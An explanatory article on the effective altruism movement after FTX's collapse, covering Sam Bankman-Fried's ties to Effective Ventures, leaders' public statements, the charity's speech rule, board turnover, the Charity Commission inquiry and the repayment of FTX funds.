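# Effective altruism after FTX: leaders' statements, Effective Ventures' boards and the investigations

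## Effective Ventures and its ties to FTX

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and act on what they find. It took shape around Oxford at the turn of the 2010s. Some followers give away a fixed share of their income, and others choose a career by how much good it will do. Many have come to favour long-term causes, such as preventing pandemics or disasters from advanced AI, because they believe future people matter too. One early EA idea was "earning to give", or taking a lucrative job to donate much of the pay. Sam Bankman-Fried, who went into trading and then cryptocurrency, became its most famous practitioner and, by 2022, the best-known donor in EA.

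Bankman-Fried started Alameda Research, a trading firm, in 2017. In 2019 he started FTX, an exchange where customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrency. According to AP (2026), it was once the second largest in the world. An exchange is supposed to keep its customers' deposits for them rather than expose them to a trading firm's risks. Early in November 2022, doubts about Alameda's finances set off a rush of withdrawals that FTX could not pay, because much of the customers' money had gone to Alameda. FTX and a number of affiliated entities filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

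A year later, a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026). In March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Reuters' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* (2026) puts the sum he stole from FTX customers at $8 billion. On 12 June 2026, three judges of the federal appeals court in Manhattan unanimously upheld the conviction. They also left in place an $11 billion forfeiture order, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026).

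Bankman-Fried's main argument on appeal was that Kaplan had wrongly kept the jury from seeing evidence that his investments were sound and that everyone would eventually have got their money back. The appeals judges answered that prosecutors did not have to prove he intended to cause a loss. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) quotes their holding that the fraud on customers was complete once he had transferred their money to Alameda, however sincerely he meant to return it.

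That reasoning is also useful outside the criminal case, because much of the argument inside EA has been about who knew what. Knowing about the fraud meant knowing that FTX was passing customers' deposits to Alameda while telling customers their money was safe. Someone could have thought Bankman-Fried was a reckless manager or a dishonest business partner without knowing this.

On 10 September 2026 Bankman-Fried asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case. According to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, the petition raises two questions, whether evidence about victims' losses belongs in a trial of this kind and whether the forfeiture is unconstitutionally large. No decision had been reported by early December. Kaplan rejected a separate request for a new trial, which Bankman-Fried had drafted himself, on 28 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's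 *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026). Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon in June, but President Trump has said publicly that he will not grant it, according to Bitcoin Magazine, which gives 2044 as the earliest year of release.

### Two charities, one dozen projects

Most of Bankman-Fried's formal ties to the movement were through Effective Ventures (EV), a group of two legally separate charities, EV UK and EV US. Each has its own board of trustees, who are legally responsible for how the charity is run. The two charities worked closely together and shared a purpose, and people in EA often spoke of them as one organisation.

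Effective Ventures began in 2011 as a shared organization for two young projects: Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a share of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. The British company, EV UK, dates from February 2012. It registered as a charity that November, according to *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the report by the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, on its investigation of EV UK.

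Over the next decade EV became a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status, bank accounts and administration to projects that are not legal entities themselves. By November 2022 it housed eleven projects and three independent researchers. The projects included the two founding ones and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and supports local groups. The other eight were the Centre for the Governance of AI, the grant-making EA Funds, Longview Philanthropy (which advises large donors), the Forethought Foundation, the educational projects BlueDot Impact and Non-Trivial, the magazine *Asterisk*, and Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford used as a conference venue.

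The name "Centre for Effective Altruism" (CEA) is ambiguous in older sources. It referred to the whole group until the group was renamed, and the project now called CEA was one part of that group. The two charities did not change names at the same time. Around the end of 2022, the head of Giving What We Can still called them "Effective Ventures Foundation" and "Centre for Effective Altruism USA". When an older source says that Bankman-Fried gave to CEA or sat on its board, "CEA" may well mean the parent charity, which was legally responsible for 80,000 Hours and its other projects. He sat on the board of the American charity, now called EV US.

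The arrangement let a new project start work without first founding a charity and share the cost of accountants and payroll with the others. Project heads made their own day-to-day decisions, but each project was legally part of its sponsor, so its staff were EV's staff and a grant to it was a grant to EV. A lawsuit or scandal at one project could therefore affect all the others, and EV had no policy for what to do if a project took a bad risk, drew hostile press or ran out of money. If a large donor turned out to have given away other people's money, the charity that had legally received it would have to deal with the problem, whichever project had spent it.

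Few people at EV had the job of thinking about that. Neither charity had a chief executive before the collapse. The volunteer trustees made the decisions an executive would normally make. They put in more hours than most charity trustees do, but had to divide those hours among a dozen projects. In mid-2022 the group had one in-house lawyer, who had started that July. She covered every project that operated in the UK and had no full-time counterpart at EV US.

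The Charity Commission found that EV UK had financial policies but did not follow them or review them regularly as its income grew, and that it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. The boards had begun to discuss reform before FTX failed but did little about it until afterwards. These would have been weaknesses in any fast-growing charity, with or without a fraudulent donor, and they reflect badly on the boards' management rather than their honesty.

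### Donor, employee, board member, funder

Bankman-Fried's ties to these organisations began at least five years before FTX collapsed. No EA organisation described them all in one place in the year and a half after the collapse, so this chronology relies on scattered sources of varying reliability.

The ties may go back to Sam Bankman-Fried's internship at Jane Street, a trading firm in New York. According to a profile on the website of Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that had invested in FTX, William MacAskill helped steer him there. MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, had co-founded both 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. How much he did is unclear, and a flattering profile by an investor is weak evidence for the claim.

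The donations that followed are much better documented, at least for 80,000 Hours. Its website lists Bankman-Fried among its donors from before 2017, in the £100,000 to £400,000 band. In May 2017 he was one of four people it listed as having given more than £100,000. 80,000 Hours reported raising around £1 million in total up to the end of 2016, so even the bottom of the band is about a tenth of that. He was then a trader in his twenties with no company of his own.

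The main source on Bankman-Fried's gifts to CEA is Michael Lewis's *Going Infinite* (2023), which draws on long access to him. Lewis writes that Bankman-Fried gave most of his Jane Street earnings to three charities, including CEA and 80,000 Hours, and became one of the biggest donors to CEA, which Tara Mac Aulay was then running from Berkeley. Although MacAskill was CEA's chief executive from July 2016 to October 2017, with Mac Aulay as chief operating officer, he said on a podcast in 2024 only that he thought both organisations had been among the recipients. Taking the money was not improper, because Bankman-Fried had earned it as salary and was donating it as the movement recommended.

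In 2017 Bankman-Fried left Jane Street and became CEA's director of development. He stayed about two months, then launched Alameda with Mac Aulay, a co-founder who also came from CEA. He seems to have had Alameda in mind already when he took the CEA job. In 2024 it was still unclear whether anyone in charge at CEA had known of the plan, and whether the job had served to hide it from Jane Street.

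MacAskill acknowledged in a footnote to his April 2024 reflections that Bankman-Fried had sat on the board, but the dates are less certain. According to MacAskill, CEA began to reform the board in mid-2019 and Bankman-Fried agreed to step down. Kerry Vaughan, a former CEA employee, wrote on Twitter that Bankman-Fried served from 2016 to 2019. The two accounts agree on when he left, but Vaughan is the only source for the start date and for the suggestion that MacAskill was personally involved in the appointment.

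If Bankman-Fried joined the board in 2016, he was briefly a donor to the charity, a board member and an employee at the same time. Even if he joined a year or so later, his term probably included the 2018 dispute at Alameda, in which several of his colleagues tried to force him out. The people at CEA who heard about the dispute would then have been hearing about a fellow board member, and a charity has more reason to look into complaints about a board member than about a former donor.

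After 2019 Bankman-Fried held no office in the group, and his tie to it was again financial, but on a larger scale. He created the FTX Foundation for his philanthropy, and within it the Future Fund, which made grants for long-term causes. EV was among the recipients. When FTX and its affiliates filed for bankruptcy, EV UK still held several million pounds from them, which it later repaid under a settlement.

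### MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky in November 2022

By then, in addition to the financial ties, two trustees of EV UK had roles in Bankman-Fried's philanthropy. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher and former grant-maker at the foundation Open Philanthropy, was chief executive of the FTX Foundation. MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund.

Both men thus had roles at the funder and the recipient when the Future Fund considered a grant to a project at EV. Beckstead ran the fund and helped govern the charity that would receive the money. MacAskill was in a similar position, though a milder one, since he only advised the fund. The Charity Commission, which describes the two roles without naming the men, concluded that it was unclear at any given time whether they were acting for EV or for the FTX Foundation.

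EV UK's governing document had provisions on conflicts of interest, but the charity did not train trustees to recognise a conflict or tell them how to raise one. Until October 2022, the month before FTX collapsed, it also did not require new trustees to disclose potential conflicts when they joined. That rule would not have covered Beckstead's and MacAskill's FTX roles, because both men were already on the board when they took them up. The Charity Commission nonetheless found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over the FTX Foundation's money, and no evidence that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. It called these gaps a risk that had not led to trouble in practice.

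MacAskill's third role, which no board oversaw, was as the best-known advocate of effective altruism. His book *What We Owe the Future*, which argues for giving great weight to the long-term future, had come out in August 2022 to wide publicity, and journalists treated him as the movement's spokesman although EA has no such office. When he talked about Bankman-Fried, he could be speaking as an old acquaintance, as a trustee with legal duties to EV, or for the movement, and listeners had no way to tell which. This hardly mattered until FTX failed. His roles then conflicted, because he was expected to explain himself as a public figure while serving as a trustee of a charity that might face claims from the bankruptcy and questions from a regulator.

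Holden Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities based on their measured results. In November 2022 he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had begun funding 80,000 Hours some years earlier, after the period of Bankman-Fried's first gifts, and in 2022 it and the FTX Foundation were the two main sources of money for long-term causes in EA. Karnofsky was not a trustee of EV, had no post at FTX, and had no legal duty to check where Bankman-Fried's money came from. But when FTX's grants stopped, many groups that had relied on them had no other funder of that size to turn to except Open Philanthropy.

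## What leaders said in public, and why they said little for so long

Karnofsky was the first of the three men to speak, on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. He spoke mainly as a funder. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Karnofsky (2022) told worried grantees that Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX. He said Open Philanthropy would pause most new grants for long-term causes for about a month, and would then have to turn down some projects it would once have funded. Asked whether raising huge sums for good causes could justify fraud, he answered "No." He would not yet say whether FTX had committed fraud, because he had read only the same tweets and news stories as everyone else. On 13 November he added a note saying that he now thought fraud very likely and was furious.

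Beckstead's team at the Future Fund resigned within hours of that post. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead and colleagues (2022) wrote that they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business that had funded their grants. They condemned any deception by FTX's leaders but did not yet know what had gone wrong.

MacAskill followed on the night of 11 November with a Twitter thread, which he copied the next day to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He thought it more likely than not that FTX's senior leaders had used customers' deposits to bail out Alameda. If they had, he wrote, he did not know whether his rage at Bankman-Fried was stronger than his sadness and self-hatred at having fallen for the deception. He rejected "ends justify the means" reasoning and pointed to warnings against it that he and others in EA had written over the years. He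 had once thought worries about the misuse of EA ideas were speculative, but conceded that he had probably been wrong. He wrote that he was ashamed if the goodwill FTX drew from those ideas had "laundered fraud".

Readers disagreed about MacAskill's repeated use of "if". The anonymous post *I'm less approving of the EA community now* argued that he was playing down the event and distancing himself from a man he had mentored, shared a board with and vouched for to Elon Musk. Another forum user read the statement as an outright denunciation with a qualifier added. The hedging was reasonable on 11 November, when the evidence consisted of press reports, but MacAskill also said little about his own part in the story, which he did know. He mentioned that he had resigned as an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, but did not describe his history with Bankman-Fried or mention Musk. Replies on the forum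 asked how close he had been to Bankman-Fried, what checks he had made before advising the Future Fund, and why he had put Bankman-Fried in touch with Musk, who was then trying to buy Twitter.

MacAskill took seventeen months to explain publicly why he had wanted to introduce Bankman-Fried to Musk. In *Personal reflections on FTX* (MacAskill, 2024), he wrote that Bankman-Fried had seen Twitter as a good investment, and that his own aim was only to put the two men in touch and let them talk. He had been in contact with Musk because Musk had pledged to give away at least half of an enormous fortune, and it mattered where the money went.

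A week after MacAskill's thread, Karnofsky (2022) explained his own reticence in *My takes on the FTX situation will (mostly) be cold, not hot*. He expected to share his reflections in weeks or months, because he found that his first reactions to news tended to be emotional overcorrections that did not hold up. He also wrote that some people reading about FTX wanted a juicy story and others wanted to hurt EA, and that many of the first group would have moved on if he waited. He did not think it was wrong in itself to care about bad press, because plenty of useful people have no time to study a cause and will judge it by what they read. He also thought he could write more honestly with fewer hostile readers to worry about.

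Karnofsky roughly kept to that timetable. In March 2023 he gave an interview to Vox and posted his reflections as comments under his old posts, where they were easy to miss until Lizka collected them in *Holden Karnofsky's recent comments on FTX*. He wrote that he had not regarded Bankman-Fried as his responsibility, since Open Philanthropy had no formal relationship with him. He wished he had asked whether Bankman-Fried's growing association with EA was a problem in itself, whoever had caused it. He also thought EA was a poor brand for reaching the wider public, because it combines global health and catastrophic risks in a way that confuses people, and he called the label self-righteous and "punchable".

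### The rule on talking about FTX

Karnofsky did not work for EV and could choose when to speak. In November and December 2022, EV's staff and trustees, including MacAskill, needed central approval to say anything publicly about FTX, whether on the forum or on a podcast. Shakeel Hashim, then CEA's head of communications, told forum readers about this rule in November. EV relaxed it a little in late December and much more in February 2023. After that, only comments on EV's relationship with FTX or on its legal structure still needed approval, though these were the subjects people most wanted to hear about from MacAskill.

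Zachary Robinson, who became chief executive of EV US in January 2023, later explained the reasoning behind the rule, relying partly on colleagues' accounts because others had designed it. EV's lawyers had warned repeatedly that public statements were dangerous. Lawyers for a bankrupt company try to recover as much money as they can for its creditors, including from charities it gave to, and they could use a careless or mistaken sentence against EV. Mistakes were easy to make because EV needed time even to work out how much FTX money it had. The money had come to two charities from several related companies, projects had already spent some of it, and some promised funds had never arrived.

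Legal privilege, the right to keep communications with lawyers secret, made it harder to speak publicly. A charity can lose privilege by disclosing the content of legal advice, and the rules differ between countries. A disclosure could have left EV with Britain's weaker protection and America's higher risk of being sued. The need to protect privilege also limited what managers could tell their own staff about why they had to keep quiet. And a statement that helped one project could lead to a lawsuit affecting all of them, including some that had no wish to discuss FTX.

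Robinson and his colleagues suspected all along that the rule was too strict. When they pressed the lawyers for reasons, the advice often turned out to be broader than necessary, and some people at EV came to believe the first advice on privilege was wrong. But the few people who could have rewritten the rule were busy with the rest of the crisis, and one of them later regretted spending so much time clearing individual requests instead of learning the law. After EV relaxed the rule, some staff stayed silent because they were confused or afraid. Two trustees, Becca Kagan and Owen Cotton-Barratt, had meant to explain the policy in public but left their boards before they did. Robinson inherited their drafts and put them aside for more urgent work.

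MacAskill's personal lawyers also told him not to speak, because people who talk about ongoing cases often regret it. His advisers expected things to be clearer by January 2023, then kept moving the date. By March, according to MacAskill, he felt ready and had written a blog post. But the law firm Mintz, which was by then investigating EV's relationship with FTX at EV's request, objected that his public account might influence what other witnesses told it. As he remembers it, Mintz said the draft was right on the line where it would consider resigning. EV generally followed Mintz's view but could not share its legal advice with him, so he had no good way to judge the objection himself. Robinson confirms that EV's lawyers strongly opposed letting him publish, partly because of the investigation.

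Mintz finished its investigation in September 2023, and by December EV had settled with the FTX bankruptcy estate. MacAskill's travels and the podcaster Sam Harris's schedule caused the last few months of delay. Harris released his interview with MacAskill, *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism* (Harris, 2024), on 1 April 2024, and MacAskill published his written reflections on 18 April.

Robinson believes the rule seriously worsened the community's understanding of what had happened and contributed to a loss of trust in prominent people and institutions. But he is "very unsure" that adopting it was a mistake. It may have spared people lawsuits they did not deserve, a benefit that, unlike the costs, nobody can see. The people in charge also didn't know enough law to overrule the lawyers with confidence.

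In the forum discussion under MacAskill's reflections, a commenter called Jason had little doubt that silence was in the personal interest of anyone who had worked for or advised the Future Fund. But a charity has purposes beyond its own legal safety, and Jason expected its lawyers to give those purposes too little weight. Another commenter, Nathan Young, suggested that a movement willing to spend millions on building its community might reasonably have risked a fraction of that on lawsuits. Jason replied that the person who spoke might not be the one who paid, because other people and organisations in EA could be sued.

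### MacAskill's lessons of April 2024

Once he could speak freely, MacAskill listed the lessons he had drawn, beginning with what he called "EA exceptionalism". Without evidence to the contrary, he wrote, people should assume that those in EA are about average for their demographic group in traits unrelated to EA, including the likelihood of committing crimes. He blamed a halo effect around Bankman-Fried, whom a successful crypto investor outside EA had described to him as "a god". He also thought he had been too trusting in general, and too quick to take membership of the movement as a sign of honesty.

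Another lesson he drew was to explain EA differently. People often confuse it with naive utilitarianism, the view that only total wellbeing matters, applied case by case without regard for ordinary moral rules. He used to treat this as other people's confusion and correct it as an afterthought, but now he wanted to present EA from the start as one part of morality. He argued that even a utilitarian has strong reasons to act with integrity and to be very suspicious of any argument for breaking common moral rules, and that nobody should be confident that utilitarianism is true.

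On Spencer Greenberg's podcast that month, he put his confidence in utilitarianism at about 3%. One listener pointed out that this is less reassuring than it sounds. Much of the remaining 97% went to the possibility that there are no moral truths, or that the right theory is one nobody has thought of. Among known theories, he was split about evenly between those in which only consequences matter and the rest. A theory of the first kind can recommend reckless maximising without being utilitarian.

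In *William MacAskill's Shortform*, MacAskill's advice on preventing another FTX was to look at how a company is governed before asking whether its founders are good people. He summed this up as "trust but verify". FTX had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer, and he thought knowing that would have helped far more than pooling opinions about Bankman-Fried. Everyone he heard from had found Nishad Singh, one of the executives who took part in the fraud, kind, thoughtful and honest. Venture capitalists and the financial press had also missed the fraud. MacAskill had AI companies particularly in mind, though he added that recent events had shown how hard it is to make governance a real check on power.

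Some listeners thought he had contrasted governance and character too sharply. He had drawn on *Why They Do It*, Eugene Soltes's book on white-collar criminals, and cited Bernard Madoff as a fraudster whom people admired. But Soltes also describes a phone call in which Madoff asked him to read out the obituary of Madoff's son and then, almost at once, changed the subject to interest rates. Colleagues may well be able to notice something wrong with such a person, and a good board still has to judge the character of the people it appoints.

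MacAskill's last lesson was to separate roles. His own roles had badly limited his ability to defend EA or help it make sense of events, and he wished he had begun enlarging EV's board and handing over his seat in 2017 or 2018. He now planned to stay off boards for a while. But he had also come to think that one organisation, CEA, should take charge of managing the movement. Rob Bensinger, a commenter, agreed. He thought the present ambiguity about who leads EA was worse than either having a leader or having none, because people wait for someone else to act and an organisation that looks like the leader has influence without accountability.

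### Driving at 30, or stopping the driver

In one of the lessons, MacAskill compared EA to a motorist in a 30 mph zone where almost everyone drives at 35. He wrote that driving at 35 may have been fine before FTX, but that people in EA should now drive at 30 because onlookers trust them less.

Jonas Vollmer replied that Bankman-Fried had been driving at 60, and that those who saw it had failed to stop him. He thought most people in EA could keep driving at 35 but must learn to enforce that limit on the people they work with, which takes courage. He worried that too much caution would make EA less productive and drive away entrepreneurs, and he doubted that extra signs of good behaviour would do much for its reputation. Another commenter, Ben Millwood, noted that MacAskill's point was about regaining trust and did not imply that 35 was wrong. The two proposals are compatible, but only Vollmer's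 addresses what went wrong at FTX, because scrupulous behaviour by everyone else would not have protected its customers.

Before FTX collapsed, Vollmer tried to discuss his worries about it, but found many people busy or afraid of passing on sensitive information. He says he did not try hard enough. A commenter called huw thought the reason was obviously that people's salaries depended on FTX's money.

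Ryan Carey went further and argued that EA had contributed to the fraud in four ways: most of FTX's leaders came from the movement, EA provided staff and investors, its reputation gave Bankman-Fried cover, and its ideology, in an extreme form, helped to motivate the crime. Carey conceded that the first two were consistent with EA having been a victim.

MacAskill's own account partly supports Carey on reputation. Before the collapse, he said publicly that Bankman-Fried planned to give away 99% of his wealth, and praised him for being a vegan who drove a Corolla. He says he believed all of it. Bankman-Fried did live in a $30 million penthouse, but he shared it with nine others, dressed shabbily and never seemed to take a holiday. MacAskill now hates that he helped Bankman-Fried's reputation at all.

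The evidence on ideology is harder to interpret. Carey relied partly on something Bankman-Fried had written online about a decade earlier, saying that stealing is not wrong in principle. In a May 2012 post, Bankman-Fried took that view but added that theft is almost never justified in practice, because society punishes it with consequences like jail. Someone who avoids theft only for that reason may steal once he expects to get away with it, so the post fits Carey's theory, but it cannot show how Bankman-Fried was reasoning ten years later. Carey also argued that EA accounts for over a tenth of history's largest financial frauds but only about a millionth of its population. That argument depends on one huge case in a very short list.

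### The case for keeping a distance

If Carey is right, EA has something to admit. Denis, a commenter with twenty years' experience at a multinational, thought that admitting it publicly would be a serious mistake. He argued that most of the public has barely heard of EA, so if its leaders announced that they should have done better, people would conclude that EA and Bankman-Fried were one and the same. This would hurt donations and EA's influence on policy. He thought EA should therefore present itself as one of Bankman-Fried's victims and distance itself firmly from him. But if someone acting for an EA organisation had contributed to the fraud, he said, that would need investigating.

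Jason replied that few outsiders would believe EA was a victim merely because EA kept saying so. They had no prior reason to think it innocent, and *Time* had reported that several of its leaders were warned about Bankman-Fried. The more EA protested without evidence that strangers could trust, the guiltier it would look. Jason added that companies in a scandal usually cut ties quickly with everyone close to it, guilty or not, which would have made MacAskill and Beckstead outcasts within weeks. EA had declined to do this because it was unfair and had nothing to do with finding the truth, so it could hardly refuse a public inquiry on the ground that companies do not hold them.

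Carey answered that the facts should come first and the defence of EA's image later, in light of those facts. Denis's plan could work only if there was nothing more to find, which outsiders could not check.

### Reputation in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 MacAskill urged people in EA to speak less carefully, though in 2024 he had asked them to behave more carefully than their neighbours. His essay *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025) was mainly about how the movement should respond to advanced AI, but in it he also complained that after FTX the core of EA had adopted a "PR mentality", in which people asked what was good for the brand before asking what was true. He did not claim to know what the right decisions had been in the first months. But he thought the habit had lingered and had failed even as PR, because its main results were a decline in online discussion and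 a growing belief that EA was a thing of the past.

He argued that EA would be controversial whatever it did, and that FTX was only one reason. The left disliked its association with billionaires, the right resented a Californian AI safety bill, and the technology industry was angry about the brief firing of Sam Altman from OpenAI. He found this "liberating", since one more controversy would now do little further harm. But his case against brand management is incomplete, because EA's poor reputation after three years of caution does not show how much worse it might have been without that caution.

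MacAskill has kept trying to separate EA from utilitarianism. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, he also still defended earning to give, but only for a minority, who should expect to give away half or more of a very high income. Mounk worried about what happens to the values of a 22-year-old who goes to Wall Street intending to donate.

Within the movement, the numbers have recovered. The summary of a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours acknowledges a "reputational hit" but reports that donations through effective giving grew by 40–50% in a year, to about $1.8 billion. More than 10,000 people had signed Giving What We Can's 10% pledge, and the community was growing by about 20% a year. These figures measure the commitment of people who already like the idea and are little guide to what everyone else thinks. In March 2026, Harris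 (2026) discussed the "post-FTX recovery" with MacAskill in *Episode 467*.

Many of those other people still first learn about EA through Bankman-Fried. On 19 November 2026 Netflix released *The Altruists*, a limited series about him and Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda. In *What Is Effective Altruism?* (2026), a Mental Floss guide for viewers, Eden Gordon called EA the philosophy that shaped FTX's founder and asked how it had influenced his actions, assuming that it had. That assumption is fair for his choice of career, since he openly gave EA as his reason for going into crypto, but it does not follow that EA explains why he took his customers' money. Other writers introduce EA differently. Levov's *Getting Good* (2026) opens with an EA conference in New York and the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that we must save a drowning child.

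The harshest recent version of the link came from the economist Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*. She noted that the AI company Anthropic, whose founders she describes as steeped in EA, made its stock market debut on the day the series came out. She accused Silicon Valley of taking the study of cost-effective aid from development economists, claiming to have invented it and using it to excuse reckless moneymaking. She wrote that Bankman-Fried used EA to justify a fraudulent empire, but she cites nothing he said or wrote that shows this. She makes a different case against Anthropic, whose founders promise to give away 80% of their wealth while the company warns investors that its technology could be catastrophic. She still treats the two as examples of one habit, the association Denis had hoped EA could avoid by keeping its distance.

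## How Effective Ventures' boards and rules changed

In the first week of the crisis, Beckstead, who sat on both of EV's boards, and MacAskill, who sat on EV UK's, recused themselves from all the boards' work on FTX. Recusal is the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, and they had one because both had worked for FTX's philanthropic arm and FTX's creditors might now make claims on the charity. On 2 December 2022 EV UK's other trustees told the Charity Commission that they were treating Beckstead and MacAskill as "non-participating" trustees.

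Recusal, which works well for occasional conflicts, was a poor fit at EV because the conflict came up constantly. MacAskill later explained that he had to stay out of many decisions that were not about FTX, because FTX's effect on the charity was still relevant to them. For example, EV could hardly approve a project's budget without considering how much money it might have to give back. As a result, he held a seat on a small board during the busiest months of its history but could take no part in much of its work.

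### Seven departures

Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned from EV UK's board in early 2023 over allegations of sexual misconduct. A law firm hired by Effective Ventures' two boards found evidence of such misconduct.

Rebecca Kagan left the board of EV US that April. In its notice, EV attributed her resignation to disagreement with the boards' strategy and approach over the previous few months, and said she planned to say more. She then decided not to, because writing about it took a toll on her and she didn't think it would make a difference. A year later she published a short statement, *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV*, with a broader complaint than the one EV had described. She had disagreed with EA's leaders as well as the board, over their actions both before and after the collapse. She wrote that some of them had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried and had then shown no interest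 in reform.

Beckstead stepped down from both boards on 23 August 2023. In *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards*, he said recusal had kept him out of a substantial fraction of the boards' business when they particularly needed engaged members. Most replies thanked him for fourteen years of work, but one reader asked why he hadn't left sooner, since his recusal had begun the previous November and nothing about it seemed to have changed. The reader argued that replacing trustees who could not act should have been one of the first things the boards did.

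MacAskill resigned from EV UK's board on 21 September, for the same reason as Beckstead. He had announced months earlier that he would leave once the charity had recruited more trustees, but recruitment was slower than he expected, and he decided not to wait because he could add little while recused. He had been a trustee for eleven years, and he called 2023 the toughest year of his life. MacAskill has since said he should have started building a larger board and handing over his seat by 2017 or 2018. That would have let him advise the Future Fund in 2022 without also being a trustee of a charity it paid. Beckstead's more serious conflict would have remained, but a larger board could have managed without him more easily.

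In early 2024, Tasha McCauley and Claire Zabel also left the board of EV UK, and Nicole Ross left the board of EV US. All three had wanted to leave earlier, McCauley and Zabel by about a year, but had stayed to help the charities through the crisis and find successors. After they left, neither board included anyone who had been a trustee when FTX collapsed.

### Whether turnover was reform

EV's leaders presented the changes as evidence that the movement had learned from FTX. Robinson wrote in the *Washington Post* in March 2024 that EA organisations had responded to FTX with "reflection and institutional reform". In an interview with Sam Harris at about the same time, MacAskill gave the turnover among leaders as his main example of change.

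Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, disagreed, writing in the thread *Recent and upcoming media related to EA* (2024) that Robinson's article "rings quite hollow". Elsewhere on the forum he said that, as far as he could tell, nobody responsible for the crisis had been removed from a leadership role. He accepted that many people had left, but thought they were often the wrong ones. He said the people he considered most serious about integrity had burned out or given up, and he named Kagan, Ross and Max Dalton, the former head of CEA. He thought it was reasonable for MacAskill and Beckstead to leave, but that legal constraints, their conflicts and appearances had left them little choice.

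The stated reasons for the departures mostly support Habryka's account. Of the seven trustees, two left because recusal had made their seats useless, three had already been trying to leave, and one left over misconduct unrelated to FTX. The seventh, Kagan, resigned in protest at how the others were handling the crisis, so it would be odd to count her departure as part of the reform. Habryka's judgements of character are harder to check, and he offered them as his own opinion.

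A commenter on *Should EVF consider appointing new board members* thought a conventional board would certainly have removed MacAskill. The commenter was unsure whether he had made mistakes before the collapse, but argued that an EV trustee needs the community's trust and that he had lost much of it. The commenter also argued that doubt about a mistake that might have been this serious should count against keeping him. That is a sensible standard, because nobody has a right to be a trustee. Applying it would also have removed two experienced trustees without any finding against them, although EV lost most of the benefit of their experience anyway because they were recused.

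The way EV chose the replacements is better evidence of reform. The boards had once favoured philosophers and people deeply involved in EA. They now gave more weight to management experience and made integrity an explicit criterion. Candidates declared their conflicts of interest and disclosed in writing any controversy that might surface about them. EV searched their social media, consulted CEA's community health team and called referees it had chosen itself as well as those the candidates had named. The heads of EV's projects could object to finalists.

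But the new boards were no more independent of Open Philanthropy, EV's main funder. When Robinson and Eli Rose joined the board of EV US in the spring of 2023, all four of its trustees were current or former Open Philanthropy staff, which one forum user called a conflict-of-interest nightmare. Two of the four, Robinson and Ross, also worked for EV. Rose later moved to EV UK's board, and the next trustee to join EV US, Anna Weldon, was Open Philanthropy's director of internal operations. This was partly because few people wanted the job. The boards met twice a week for many months, British law makes it very hard to pay trustees, and until EV settled with the FTX estate, it could not show candidates the legal advice that explained what they would be taking on. By October 2024, one board had four members and the other had three, which Robinson considered too few for a charity that meant to continue.

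### The Charity Commission's inquiry

EV UK reported itself to its regulator, the Charity Commission, on 19 November 2022, eight days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. On 19 December, the Commission opened a statutory inquiry, a formal investigation in which it can demand documents. It did so several times, from both the trustees and third parties, and published its report on 22 May 2024.

The inquiry examined the charity's money and whether the trustees had met their legal duty to protect it. It also examined governance, including the trustees' relationships with funders and their handling of conflicts.

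The Commission found that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" in handling the FTX money. EV UK held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates, and the trustees set it all aside. In Britain, anyone who deals with property they suspect to be criminal risks committing a money-laundering offence, even if they are only trying to return it. The trustees therefore asked the National Crime Agency for a formal defence against such a charge, and the agency granted it.

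The Commission was more critical of governance. It named the lack of training on conflicts of interest and the neglected financial policies as weaknesses. But the trustees had cooperated fully, and the Commission concluded that they had sought to fix these weaknesses "at the earliest opportunity". That is a fair description of their response from November 2022, but a generous one if it covers the period before the collapse, when EV UK had already outgrown its rules and the boards put off reform. The Charity Commission (2024) announced that it had found no improper conduct by the trustees, and its head of investigations, Amy Spiller, described the charity as "on a surer footing for the future".

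Robinson has pointed out that EV had already made the reforms the report mentions, so it made none of them on the regulator's recommendation. The Commission did give formal advice in January 2024, including guidance on safeguarding, where it thought EV UK's revised policies could still be stronger. The trustees had filed a second incident report in February 2023, about a historic safeguarding matter that became part of the inquiry.

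The Commission cleared EV UK of mishandling the aftermath, a narrower matter than the one Kagan resigned over. It made no finding on whether the trustees should have taken Bankman-Fried's money, or on how anyone in the movement responded to warnings about him. It also had no authority over EV US, which had received most of the money.

### Repaying the FTX money

EV announced in December 2023 that both charities had settled with the FTX bankruptcy estate, which collects the company's remaining assets for its creditors. Together they paid $26,786,503, all they had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. According to the Charity Commission, EV UK's share was $4,246,503. That leaves $22,540,000, about 84% of the total, for EV US.

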